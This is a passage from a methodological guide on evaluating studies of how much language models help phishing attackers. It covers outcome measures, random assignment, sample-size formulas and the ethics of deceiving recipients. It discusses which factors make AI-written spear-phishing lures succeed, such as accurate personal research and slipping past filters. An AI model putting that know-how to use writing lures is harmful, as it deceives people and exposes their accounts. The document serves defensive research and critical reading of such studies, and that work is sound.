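| 3 | 2.5 points |
| 30 | 1.0 point |

With only one email from each source, doubling the number of recipients would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from how effective each email happens to be. Dividing the same recipients among more emails takes little extra work and reduces the uncertainty much more.

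Giving both writers the same stories also helps, because τ then covers only the variation between emails about the same story. That variation can still be large. At San Antonio, the model's lead in clicks was −0.3 points for the supervisor story, 3.7 for the eclipse story and 0.4 for the job offer. Three other stories might have produced a noticeably different average.

When a model writes a separate email to every recipient, strong and weak emails tend to balance out, provided that the model doesn't keep reusing the same idea. But the generic group may all receive a single email. If that email is weak, personalisation will look better than it is, and if it is strong, personalisation will look worse. A researcher can reduce this risk by dividing the generic group among ten or more different emails.

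The language model and the human writer should get the same number of attempts. For their generic lure, Czybik and colleagues had GPT-4o write three candidates and picked the one that best suited the experiment. A real attacker could do that too, but the choice adds some human judgement to the model's work. If the human writer gets only one attempt, part of any difference in success may come from the selection.

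### Which model, and how much help it gets

A study's result also depends on which model the researchers use and how hard they try to get good work out of it. AI researchers call that effort elicitation. It can include better instructions, several rounds of revision, access to web search, or further training on examples.

The studies here made modest efforts, usually for a reason. Bethany and colleagues started from the initial drafts of both GPT-4 and the human. Weinz and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because it was free, and paying for a better model might have put off an attacker who wanted to keep costs low. Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own hardware, partly to protect the recipients' data and partly to represent an attacker who avoids online services. They gave one model extra training to produce properly structured emails, but didn't try to find the best combination.

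Those choices suit particular attackers, but they don't show how well a determined attacker with a better model could do. Czybik and colleagues therefore call their click rates a lower bound. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the researchers' local models.

They also argue, less convincingly, that their human-written lures set an upper bound for more advanced models. Those lures show what one expert achieved in seven minutes per person. In that time, a model could read far more about each recipient, check its facts and write several versions, so there is no reason it couldn't do better than the expert.

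### What older results say about newer models

A recently published study may have used an old model. Francia and colleagues published their survey in September 2026 but used a model from 2024, and far more capable models were available by the time the paper appeared. Studies of older models can still be useful, but some of their findings will stay valid longer than others.

Findings about what people respond to should last fairly well. The San Antonio employees trusted a message from their supervisor regardless of who wrote it, and a newer model would not change that. Demonstrations that an attack is possible also remain valid, because criminals can keep using old models they have downloaded. The click rates may not last, since staff and email filters can adapt.

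Comparisons between models and humans go out of date much sooner. GPT-4's emails did much worse than the V-Triad emails in the earlier experiment, whereas the automated emails in the study by Heiding and colleagues did as well as those written by human experts. The two experiments used different recipients and different human-written emails, so the change in results is not a reliable measure of progress.

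The mistakes of older systems suggest where newer ones could improve. In Maroni's offline tests, the system picked the right full name from several candidates only 51 percent of the time. In the experiment, five of the 28 students received a personalised lure with the wrong name, and none of them clicked. Fourteen of the 28 got a lure about something relevant to them, and 7 of them clicked, compared with 1 of the other 14.

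If those rates held, a system that always found a relevant topic would raise the click rate from 29 to 50 percent, even if its writing did not improve. The samples are very small, and people whose interests are easy to find online may be more likely to click anyway. But the rates suggest that newer models could gain more from better research than from better writing. An experiment like the one at San Antonio would not measure that gain, because the researchers gave both writers the story in advance.

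Researchers can keep results comparable over time by including the same older model in each new experiment. For example, they could send lures written by GPT-4o, a current model and a human to similar people in the same weeks. The next team could then include GPT-4o again, if it was still available. A model with downloadable weights is a better choice for this purpose, because a company can withdraw an online model at any time.

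## Choosing the outcome: clicks, credentials, reports or stated intentions

Which of two lures works better can depend on which recipient actions the researchers count. In a hypothetical campaign, an insurance company sends two lures, each to 1,000 randomly chosen employees. The first, written by a language model, offers photos from the summer party, and the second, written by a person, asks the recipient to correct an expense claim. Both links lead to a copy of the company's login page.

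| Step | Party photos (model) | Expense claim (human) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delivered to the inbox | 950 | 950 |
| Recorded as opened | 600 | 500 |
| Clicked | 180 | 110 |
| Submitted a login | 27 | 66 |
| Submitted a valid login | 18 | 60 |
| Reported the email | 40 | 95 |

The model's lure, the photos, gets clicks on 18 percent of emails sent, compared with 11 percent for the expense claim, so it looks 1.6 times as successful. Measured by submissions, it looks less than half as successful, with a rate of 2.7 percent compared with 6.6 percent. Many people want to see the photos, but few expect to log in for them, whereas someone correcting an expense claim expects a login page. Of those who click on the photo lure, 85 percent leave without entering anything.

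The two rates are connected:

submission rate = click rate × share of clickers who submit

The risk ratio for clicks therefore equals the risk ratio for submissions only if the same share of clickers submits in both groups. In the San Antonio experiment, the job offer written by the model got slightly more clicks but slightly fewer submissions than the one written by a human, though both differences could be due to chance. Czybik and colleagues report their main result in clicks, with rates of 10.0 percent for automated personalised lures and 3.9 percent for generic ones. The relative increase in stolen passwords could be larger or smaller.

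The right outcome to measure depends on the attack. A click may be enough if the page exploits a flaw in the browser. To steal a password, the attacker needs the target to submit it. Some frauds need only a reply, and a lure without a link has no click rate.

### From sending to opening

A sending log shows only that the researchers' server handed the emails over. The recipient's mail system may then reject an email, hold it in quarantine or put it in the junk folder. Researchers can check for this by adding their own test mailboxes to the recipient list and seeing where the emails end up.

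Attackers have to get their emails past the filter, so an experiment that leaves this step out can miss uplift. Suppose a filter stops 500 of 1,000 identical generic lures but only 100 of 1,000 tailored ones. If 10 percent of the delivered emails of each kind get a click, the tailored lures bring in 90 clicks and the generic ones 50. An experiment can't detect that difference if its organisers arrange for the filter to let every lure through, as the German university did.

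To find out who opened an email, researchers usually include an invisible image stored on their own server. When the recipient's email program displays the message, it fetches the image, and the server logs the request. Many programs block outside images by default, so a person can read the email without the server logging anything. The server can also log emails that nobody opened, because Apple's Mail app has offered a privacy setting since 2021 that fetches such images in the background.

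Clicks provide a partial check on the opens recorded by a tracking image. If 100 people clicked and the server logged no image request from 20 of them, the image probably misses about a fifth of readers, assuming that clickers use the same email programs as everyone else. This check doesn't measure how many of the recorded opens are false.

Clicks per open would be a poor way to compare lures even if opens could be counted perfectly, because the sender's name and the subject line are part of the lure. Suppose two lures each go to 1,000 people. If 800 people open the first and 80 click, while 200 open the second and 40 click, the first has deceived twice as many people despite having half the click rate per open.

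A result can also be impossible to interpret if its denominator is unclear. Pavlica (2025), a thesis from Tallinn University of Technology, describes a simulation with 430 participants in which 57 percent of emails were opened, 46 percent of links were clicked, and 25 percent of users entered credentials. If the 46 percent is a share of all recipients, just over half of those who clicked entered credentials. If it is a share of those who opened the email, only about 26 percent of recipients clicked, and nearly all of them entered credentials. We therefore can't tell whether the login page put off many of the people who clicked or almost none.

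### What a recorded click can mean

Many organisations use security software that follows links in incoming emails to look for malicious pages. On the researchers' server, such a visit can look just like a click by the recipient.

False clicks distort a comparison differently from unseen emails. Suppose that 10 percent of people who see a generic lure click, as do 20 percent of those who see a tailored one:

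| What happens | Generic | Tailored | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the lure, and only people click | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 30 percent of people never see it | 7% | 14% | 7 points | 2.0 |
| Software adds 5 clicks per 100 lures | 15% | 25% | 10 points | 1.7 |

Unseen emails shrink the difference in click rates between the two groups but don't change the ratio, while clicks made by software shrink the ratio but don't change the difference. This holds only if the problem affects both groups equally. A scanner might check one copy of an identical generic email and skip the rest, but check every tailored email because each is new. It would then add clicks mainly to the tailored group, and could create an apparent uplift even if tailoring had no effect.

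Researchers can estimate the number of software clicks by sending the same lures to mailboxes that nobody reads. They can also look for clicks that come from a security company's network or within a second or two of delivery. Deleting every fast click would also remove some human ones, because some people click at once. Researchers should choose their rule for excluding clicks before they see the results, and apply it to both groups.

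Clicks by people are ambiguous too. Some people click because they believe the email, and others because they suspect it and are curious about the page. A security analyst who receives a report may open the link to investigate, and the server will then record a click for the employee who reported the email.

Companies that sell phishing simulations sometimes publish the share of people who clicked at least once over a long period. In vendor data from Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026), 30.27 percent of staff in technical development clicked at least once in a year. If each of them had received ten lures and all were equally likely to click, a click rate of only 3.5 percent per lure would have produced that figure. Comparing the annual figure with the click rate from a single email would therefore make these employees look far more gullible than they are.

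Sophos' *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly*, a blog post from another security vendor, dismisses click rates as uninformative because one victim is enough to let an attacker in. That is reasonable for a lure sent to a whole company. If 500 people each have a 10 percent chance of clicking, at least one almost certainly will, and doubling the rate barely changes the chance that someone clicks.

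It is much weaker for spear phishing, where there may be only a few targets. With five targets, raising the click rate from 10 to 20 percent raises the chance of at least one click from 41 to 67 percent, an improvement an attacker would notice.

### Credentials and compromised accounts

Some people who fill in a fake login form type nonsense, either to test the page or to annoy the sender. In the insurance company's campaign, 9 of the 27 logins from the photo lure were false, compared with 6 of the 66 from the expense lure. An experiment that records only whether someone typed something would count everyone who entered a false login as a victim.

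The Indiana experiment avoided this by having the university's login service check each password. Such a check can miss victims who mistype their real password, even though an attacker might get the correct one on a second attempt. Researchers should also count people rather than submissions, since one person may submit several times.

People submit credentials less often than they click, so comparisons based on submissions are less precise. In Pistachio's data, 1.57 percent of users submitted credentials in their first simulation. At that rate, about 16 people in a group of 1,000 would submit credentials, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change the result.

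A valid password may not be enough to get into an account, because many organisations also require a second check, such as a code from the employee's phone. Most experiments stop before this check, since attempting it would mean breaking into someone's account. The number of valid passwords collected is therefore roughly an upper limit on the number of accounts the lure would have compromised.

### Reports and the time they save

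Reporting is the only action in the chain that helps the defender. A security team that learns of a lure can block the link, remove copies from other inboxes and reset the passwords of people who have already fallen for it. A report may therefore protect everyone else who received the email, rather than only the one person protected by not clicking.

Report rates vary widely between organisations. Fortra's *2025 phishing simulation benchmark report* (2025), which is vendor data, puts the average at about 10 percent, while at Walmart more than twice as many employees reported the lures as clicked on them. Part of such a gap may come from how easy reporting is, since some people have a button in their email program and others have to find the right address. Someone who phones the help desk or warns a colleague may not be counted.

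CREST's *Phishing your staff*, guidance from a British research centre on security threats, warns that people are unlikely to report quickly, or at all, if they fear punishment. A low report rate might therefore mean that the lure was convincing, or that staff were afraid to admit they had clicked. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by recording reports from clickers and non-clickers separately.

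The number of reports also says nothing about whether they came in time. Suppose the insurance company's security team needs 15 minutes after the first report to remove a lure from every inbox:

| Time after sending | Party photos | Expense claim |
|---|---|---|
| First click | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| First report | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Lure removed from all inboxes | 65 minutes | 25 minutes |
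| Valid logins submitted before removal | 12 of 18 | 9 of 60 |

The expense lure collected more than three times as many valid logins as the photo lure over the whole test. If the security team had responded, it would have collected fewer, because someone recognised and reported it 5 minutes after the first click, compared with 48 minutes for the photo lure. Until the first report, an attacker can use stolen logins without anyone looking for them.

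In most experiments, the lures stay in people's inboxes until the experiment ends, so the totals include clicks that a real security team might have prevented. Researchers can use the timestamps to calculate how many people clicked or logged in before the first report, or within any reasonable response time after it.

The first click and the first report both tend to come earlier when there are more recipients, because there are more people who might act quickly. A first report after 10 minutes in a group of 5,000 therefore can't be compared directly with one after 10 minutes in a group of 50. The share of all submissions that came before the first report is easier to compare, although it also depends on the number of recipients.

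Early reports may be less useful against lures that a language model has tailored to each person. When someone reports a generic lure, the security team can search for identical copies. Tailored lures may have different senders, subjects and stories, so the first report may not help the team find the others. A study of uplift should therefore record how many other lures the team could find from each report.

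Some vendors combine clicks and reports into a ratio, which can improve even when fewer people report. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives further results from Pistachio's data on 123,692 users at 648 organisations. The number of reports per click rose from 1.3 at three months into the training programme to 1.8 at twelve months. Between the sixth and twelfth months, reports fell by 19 percent, but the ratio still improved by about 11 percent because clicks fell by 27 percent.

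Those figures also don't show that the training worked. The groups at each stage overlapped but were not identical, and users received an average of 3.5 simulations at the six-month stage and 2.8 at the twelve-month stage. If the figures count people who acted at least once, fewer simulations could explain some of the fall in both clicks and reports.

### Asking people what they would do

Some researchers ask people how they would respond to a lure, which avoids the ethical problems of deceiving them. This lets the researchers study details that would be hard to justify using in a real inbox, such as the names of coworkers.

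In the survey by Francia and colleagues, the 180 US workers supplied the facts about themselves, and GPT-4o wrote each of them two emails at each of the four levels of detail, although four of the emails failed to generate. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. This produced 1,436 ratings:

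| Information given to the model | Average convincingness | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Name and job title added | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Responsibilities added | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Coworker and project added | 64.3 | 43.0% |

When Francia and colleagues fitted a straight-line trend, convincingness rose by 2.40 points per level (95 percent confidence interval 1.29 to 3.51). The odds of stated clicking rose by 28 percent per level (interval 13 to 46 percent). The increase was uneven, though. Adding responsibilities made no difference to stated clicking, and only the fourth level was clearly above the first.

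Francia and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.29, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of rates. The rate of "yes" answers was only 1.35 times as high at the fourth level (43.0%) as at the first (31.9%). The odds, which are the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of other answers, were 1.6 times as high (43.0 ÷ 57.0 = 0.75, compared with 31.9 ÷ 68.1 = 0.47). The reported odds ratio is larger because their statistical model estimates the change for a given person, and people differ greatly in how readily they say they would click.

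Personalisation also seemed to discourage reporting. Of the answers other than opening the link, reporting the email fell from 37 percent at the first level to 28 percent at the fourth, while deleting it rose from 14 to 20 percent. As a share of all answers, reporting fell from about 25 to 16 percent. If people behave the same way at work, personalised lures also give the security team less warning, an advantage to the attacker that click rates don't measure.

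Participants' written explanations show why more detail doesn't always help. They mentioned personalisation as making an email more convincing 220 times and less convincing 109 times. One person was suspicious of an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any. The channel could also make an email less convincing. Of the 62 comments about it, 58 were negative, often because the participant would have expected such a request by phone or in a chat program.

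This is good evidence about which details persuade people. Every participant rated emails from all four levels, so differences between participants can't explain the trend. Participants could also notice false details that a stranger would miss, because the emails were about their own jobs. But they had supplied the facts themselves, so the model started with better information than an attacker would usually find. An attacker's mistakes would probably cancel out more of the benefit.

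The survey cannot provide a real click rate. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing but said they would open the link 36.9 percent of the time, presumably imagining how they would react if they didn't know. They also weren't busy with other work, had no genuine emails to compare with, and could not ignore a message, as many people probably do with a suspicious email. Even the least personalised emails got a stated click rate of 31.9 percent, about eight times the actual rate for generic lures in the German experiment. The two studies used different people and emails, but such a large gap suggests that stated click rates are a poor estimate of actual ones.

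### A small pilot and its headlines

In an earlier pilot, the same research group compared text messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by people (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*; journal version August 2026). Each of 25 volunteers received 12 printed messages written for them, six from each source. They ranked the messages from most to least likely to make them click, then marked the point in the ranking above which they would click.

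Participants placed 42 of GPT-4's 150 messages (28.0 percent) and 32 of the 150 human ones (21.3 percent) above that point. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.9 points in favour of the humans to 16.3 points in favour of GPT-4, so the pilot shows neither that GPT-4 was better nor that the two were equally good. The average rankings were almost identical, at 6.41 for GPT-4 and 6.59 for the humans.

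The human messages came from students who had about 15 minutes to write up to four of them. Most of the students left a placeholder instead of inventing a web address, and the researchers replaced it with a shortened link. Ten of the 25 participants said that shortened links worried them, which may have disadvantaged the human messages. GPT-4's messages were also at a disadvantage because two-thirds of them contained emojis, which some participants found suspicious. They were about 40 percent longer than the human messages. The estimated advantage for GPT-4 shrank when the researchers accounted for topic and length.

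The topic of a message made a clearer difference than its writer. Participants said they would click on 38 percent of messages about their jobs, compared with 19 percent about their hobbies and 17 percent about something they had posted on social media. As in the email survey, these results are better evidence of what makes a story persuasive than of how often it would succeed.

News coverage in September 2026 made the result sound much firmer. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that people were more likely to fall for AI-generated scams, and that the messages had "fooled" them 28 percent of the time compared with 21 percent. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) gave the same percentages and described students sending scam messages to the participants. In the study, participants sorted printed messages during an interview, and none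 of them received a scam text or clicked a link.

Both outlets also reported that AI matched or beat humans about 80 percent of the time. In the paper, GPT-4 had the higher stated click rate for 12 of the 25 participants, the humans had the higher rate for 7, and the two tied for 6. GPT-4 therefore matched or beat the humans for 18 of 25 participants, or 72 percent, and the humans matched or beat GPT-4 for 13, or 52 percent.

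KSL added that messages mentioning a coworker were 2.3 times more likely to get a click than those from a generic organisation. This figure appears to be the odds ratio of 2.29 from the email survey, which compared the fourth level of detail with the first. For the comparison KSL describes, the survey's stated click rates were 47.3 and 31.0 percent, a ratio of about 1.5. Even that ratio includes the effect of the other details in the coworker emails.

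The news reports were closer to the pilot's earlier abstract than to its final version. The earlier abstract of *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* described the model's messages as "often perceived as more convincing", but that claim was no longer in the published paper when the news reports appeared.

### Ratings by people who are not the targets

Asking strangers to rate a personalised lure is an even less direct way to measure behaviour. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026) used five language models to write emails based on people's public Instagram posts. The 70 online participants, none of whom were those Instagram users, rated screenshots of either these emails or attacks from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's archive.

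On a scale from 1 to 5, average suspicion was 2.75 for the model's phishing emails and 4.44 for the archived ones. Harmless emails included for comparison scored 3.11 among people who saw the model's phishing and 2.83 among those who saw the archived phishing, so participants found the model's phishing slightly less suspicious than the harmless emails.

That comparison is less alarming than it sounds. The harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and an old business email addressed to someone else can easily look odd. The researchers had also removed links and personal identifiers from the screenshots, which took away some of the evidence a real recipient would use.

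A stranger can tell that an email contains personal details but not whether they are true. In this study, the more personalised an email seemed, the less suspicious people found it (correlation −0.49). False details put off the workers in the email survey, but strangers can't spot them, so strangers' ratings will tend to make inaccurate personalisation look more effective than it is.

The researchers also had language models judge nearly 18,000 of the generated emails for qualities such as persuasiveness. These judge models rated 78 to almost 100 percent of the emails persuasive, depending on which model had written them, compared with 32.7 percent of the archived phishing emails. Their labels matched those of human annotators 97.75 percent of the time on a sample of 150 emails. This agreement shows that the models applied the scoring rules much as people did, but not that emails with high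 scores get more clicks.

The archived emails may also have been a weak baseline. Language models had selected them as spear phishing, using a definition that included personalisation, but the judges later found only 8.6 percent of them personalised. Many were probably closer to generic phishing, so the gap in ratings may largely reflect whether the emails were tailored.

Researchers can check how well such ratings predict clicks by sending the same lures to similar people in an embedded experiment. If the lures with the highest ratings also got the most clicks, researchers could use surveys to cheaply narrow down dozens of versions before testing a few in the field. They would still need the field test to measure how many people click.

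## Assigning recipients and deciding how many are needed

Researchers have to decide carefully who gets which lure, because some people click much more than others. In the San Antonio experiment, employees in student jobs clicked on 14.1 percent of the lures, and those in miscellaneous other roles on 8.5 percent. If the model's emails had gone mainly to employees in student jobs and the human-written ones mainly to those in other roles, the model would have seemed much better even if the emails were equally persuasive.

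Random assignment prevents this by having a computer assign each recipient to a group at random. The groups then differ only by chance, even in traits nobody measured, such as how busy people are. Researchers can also randomize separately within each type of job, so that every group has a similar proportion of students.

### What breaks random assignment

To compare tailored and generic lures fairly, researchers can search for everyone first, then randomly assign lure types only among the people they find. A model can't tailor a lure to someone it finds nothing about, but giving generic lures only to those people would bias the comparison. Suppose that people with a web presence click on 8 percent of lures of any kind, perhaps because they often get email from strangers, and the rest click on 4 percent. Tailoring would then appear to double the click rate even if it had no effect. Czybik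 and colleagues sent tailored lures only to people with a web presence, but randomly chose 600 such people to receive generic lures instead, which allows a fairer comparison.

Researchers can also undo random assignment by leaving people out of the analysis. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a study of health care staff, randomly divided about 830 people between two questionnaires, one of which included a message meant to influence their security behaviour. Only 82 completed one, and the main comparison of click rates left out everyone else. If the two versions appealed to different kinds of people, those 82 were no longer two random groups. The same problem arises in a phishing experiment if researchers discard recipients whose profiles turned out badly, because nobody in the generic group would be discarded for that reason.

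Colleagues can also warn each other. The measured result should include some of this effect, since a real generic attack also succeeds less often when one recipient alerts the next. But if an office receives both generic and tailored lures, someone who spots a generic one may put colleagues on guard against the tailored ones too. An attacker who sent only tailored lures would not face warnings prompted by generic ones, so the experiment may underestimate how well tailored lures work.

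Assigning whole teams to the same group reduces this spillover. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) used this approach at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs to test whether information or a practice lure made staff more careful. The researchers randomly assigned 184 organisational units, with 10,929 employees in total, to four groups. Even so, after the first lure, everyone in one division learned from an online notice that the email was fake, including people who were not supposed to know. The researchers therefore analysed the results with and without that division. Leaving it out removed 2,935 people and made the remaining groups less alike.

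Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, tried the opposite approach in a year-long exercise at 20 companies with the same owner. They randomly assigned employees to 30 groups so that people in the same department would be less likely to warn each other. This can stop people from comparing identical emails, but not from telling each other that a test is under way.

Groups are also harder to compare when their emails are delivered at different rates. In the German experiment, 99.0 percent of the human's tailored lures were delivered, but only 80.1 percent of the model's generic ones. The model's tailored lures got 3.3 times as many clicks as its generic lures per email sent, but 2.8 times as many per email delivered. The figure per email delivered is fairer if the missing emails went to dead addresses, but the figure per email sent would be fairer if a filter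 had blocked them because of their content.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of training with no training at UC San Diego Health, and had a more extreme delivery problem. In each of two months, a wrong setting sent nearly all the lures for one untrained subgroup into quarantine. Keeping those people in the analysis would have made untrained staff seem unusually good at resisting phishing, so the researchers excluded the affected subgroup for that month.

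The sending date can also affect click rates. At the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, most staff were on leave in July and August, so a lure sent then would probably get fewer clicks than the same lure in September. Researchers can spread such effects evenly across the lures by sending them all in random order over the same days.

If an exercise is already over, statistical methods can correct some of the bias in its results. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Embedded Phishing Exercises* (Siadati, Palka and colleagues, 2017) presents corrections for several sources of bias, developed using data from 115,080 emails sent to 19,180 people. But such corrections need data on whatever caused the bias, whereas random assignment also balances factors that nobody recorded.

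### How many people each group needs

Random assignment still leaves differences due to chance, which shrink as the groups grow. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to compare two rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the click rates the researchers expect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 percent test, meaning that if the lures are equally effective, the experiment will wrongly find a difference in one direction or the other only 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent power, meaning that it will detect a true difference of the expected size 80 percent of the time.

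Suppose the researchers expect 4 percent of people to click on a generic lure and 10 percent on a tailored one:

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0900) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 280 per group

Now suppose they expect 10.9 and 12.2 percent, the rounded rates for the two writers at San Antonio:

n = 7.84 × (0.0971 + 0.1071) ÷ 0.013² ≈ 9,500 per group

With the unrounded rates, the formula gives about 10,600, so roughly 10,000 is a sensible target. The second difference is about a fifth of the first, but detecting it requires more than thirty times as many people because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The San Antonio experiment had about 4,500 people per writer. If the difference it measured was the true one, an experiment of that size would detect it less than half the time.

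Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people among four groups. By the same arithmetic, a study needs only about 16 people per group to distinguish a 12 percent click rate from a 54 percent one. It would need about 9,700 per group to distinguish 54 percent, their rate for fully automated emails, from 56 percent, their rate for automated emails with human help.

The required number also depends on the starting rate and on how many comparisons the researchers plan. Ho and colleagues wanted 90 percent power, which means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, to detect a difference of five points. Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent would then require about 580 people per group, but a fall from 50 to 45 percent would require about 2,090. They planned for the harder case, with 2,095 per group, and raised this to 2,693 because they intended to make three comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm.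 Comparing every pair of groups in a four-group experiment requires six comparisons.

Other features of an experiment can also increase the number of people needed. If a tenth of the emails will not arrive, each group needs 311 people instead of 280. If the experiment measures submitted credentials instead of clicks, and only a quarter of clickers submit them, the rates being compared fall from 4 and 10 percent to 1 and 2.5 percent, and each group needs about 1,200 people.

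Assigning whole teams also requires more people, because teammates tend to behave alike. The researchers have to multiply the sample size by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of people in a team and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar teammates are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. With teams of 60 and a ρ of only 0.02, the multiplier is 2.18, which raises the number of people needed from 280 to about 610. Each group would then have only ten teams, so one unusual team could still distort the result.

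### Checking the San Antonio result

At San Antonio, 544 of 4,477 people clicked in the model's emails and 508 of 4,652 in the human's, a difference of 1.23 percentage points. The standard error is:

√(0.1215 × 0.8785 ÷ 4,477 + 0.1092 × 0.8908 ÷ 4,652) ≈ 0.0067, or 0.67 points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, from about −0.1 to 2.5 points. The difference divided by its standard error gives a z-score of about 1.84, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the two-sided 5 percent level. If the emails were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6.6 percent of the time.

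Bethany and colleagues calculated the same value, 1.84, but their table marks it with a star for significance at the 5 percent level. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the model's favour, would halve the 6.6 percent to 3.3 percent and might explain the star. Such a test is only appropriate if researchers decide beforehand to ignore any advantage for the human. Bethany and colleagues also report correcting for multiple tests. Applying the correction they name to all twelve tests in their table would raise the two-sided figure to about 16 percent and the one-sided figure to about 8 percent, neither of which is significant at the 5 percent level.

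Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the two writers were equally good. To show that, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. If that limit is three points, the whole interval lies within it and the emails count as equally effective, but if it is one point, the experiment can't settle the question, because the model's true advantage could be as large as 2.5 points.

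### When thousands of people test one lure

Even that interval is too narrow for a claim about the writers in general, because it leaves out the variation between emails by the same writer. Treating the three stories as the sample roughly accounts for this variation and gives the model an average lead of 1.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4.1 to 6.6. Three stories are too few for a reliable estimate, but the wide interval shows how poorly they predict the result for another story.

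The problem is worst when each group receives a single lure. At UC San Diego Health, 7.6 percent of recipients clicked on a lure about enrolling for benefits and 30.8 percent on one about holiday policy. Each went to more than 14,000 people. If a person had written the first lure and a model the second, a standard test would have found a large and highly significant advantage for the model. But the experiment would have compared only two emails, and the holiday lure might have done just as well if a person had written it. Tóth and colleagues found a wider range among their 31 templates, from 0 to 36 percent, although some went to only one or two of the 30 groups.

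Each generic group in the German experiment also received only one lure. One group got a password-reset email from earlier training, and the other got a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. The similar click rates, 4.1 and 3.7 percent, are therefore weak evidence about whether people or models write better generic lures, even though 3,653 of these emails arrived.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the same weakness in psychology experiments. Researchers show participants a few photographs or texts meant to represent a whole category, but seldom account for the fact that they could have picked others.

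If each group receives many lures, researchers can analyse the results with a statistical model that allows for differences between them:

log-odds of a click = a + b × (1 if a language model wrote the lure, 0 if a person did) + lure effect + department effect

The value *b* is the difference between the writers. The lure effect is a random effect, which means the analysis estimates how much lures by the same writer vary, and widens the interval for *b* if they vary a lot. The department effect similarly allows for colleagues behaving alike. This method doesn't work with only one lure per writer, because the analysis then can't separate the effect of the writer from that of the lure.

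Ho and colleagues had less need for random lure effects because their trained and untrained groups received the same lures, so a good lure raised the click rate in both. When researchers compare writers, each lure comes from only one writer, so its strengths and weaknesses affect only that writer's click rate.

Researchers should also report the result for each lure, because an average doesn't show how much the results vary. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) gives an example from an experiment in which students chose partners from photographs. On average, students chose Black partners about equally often whether they stood in an expansive pose or a constricted one. But they chose one man 13 percent of the time in the expansive pose and 47 percent in the constricted one, and about half of the individual results were statistically significant. A model's lures might likewise do much better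 than a person's for some stories and much worse for others.

Simonsohn argues that five to ten carefully chosen examples can be enough, because the aim should be to check whether researchers are right about what causes an effect. That suits a study of why tailoring works. It is less suited to estimating how much an attacker gains on average, because a handful of lures may not represent what the attacker would send.

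Researchers should also publicly register their analysis plan before sending any messages. A result with a z-score of 1.84 could easily become statistically significant if, after seeing the data, they changed the denominator, excluded some suspiciously fast clicks or switched to a one-sided test. The plan should fix these choices, along with the main outcome, the comparisons, the number of lures and recipients, and the smallest difference that would matter.

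### Checklist for a published study

- Did the researchers draw lots among people who could all have received any of the lures?
- How many people did each group lose between assignment and analysis, and did the groups lose them for the same reasons?
- Did all the lures go out over the same days, and could recipients in different groups warn each other?
- How many different lures did each writer produce, and does the study give a result for each?
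- If the researchers assigned whole teams, did their analysis allow for teammates behaving alike?
- Did they register the outcome, exclusions and comparisons in advance?
- Does the study give the counts needed to recalculate the confidence interval, and is the interval narrow enough to support the conclusion, including any claim that two lures worked equally well?

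## Running the study ethically

Researchers normally need informed consent, which means telling people what a study involves and letting them refuse. In an embedded phishing experiment, telling people which emails are fake would change the behaviour the researchers want to measure. But if the researchers say nothing, they deceive people who never agreed to take part, some of whom may end up embarrassed, anxious or in trouble with their managers. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz call ethics and accuracy "contradictory forces" in designing these experiments.

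Their own standard is strict. An ethical experiment exposes participants to no risk at all, and the participants or their representatives can verify this. Ethics boards at American universities have more room for judgement. According to Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, a board may waive consent if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare
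- the researchers could not practicably do the work without it
- participants will get the missing information afterwards, whenever possible

Even a harmless imitation of the phishing emails that employees receive all the time can add risk, because it comes from their own employer or university instead of a criminal. People who feel tricked by their security team may be slower to ask it for help.

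### Whether to tell people afterwards

Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson examined these conditions in 2007 in *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments*. They argued that a phishing study should not harm anyone's welfare as long as the researchers protect any personal information people reveal. They also thought that deception does not violate a right, because the law does not recognise an absolute right to know the truth.

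Finn and Jakobsson also suggested that leaving out the debriefing could sometimes be kinder. Someone who ignores a fake email, or clicks and sees an error page, may never think about it again. If that person becomes upset, it is probably because the researchers later explained what happened.

This argument drew a sharp reply from kc (2009), in *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, a post on the blog of the internet research group CAIDA. If people would be upset to learn that researchers had deceived them, that is a reason to doubt the deception rather than hide it more thoroughly. Hiding it also takes away people's chance to complain or withdraw their data. In a large workplace, some people may still learn about the experiment from rumours.

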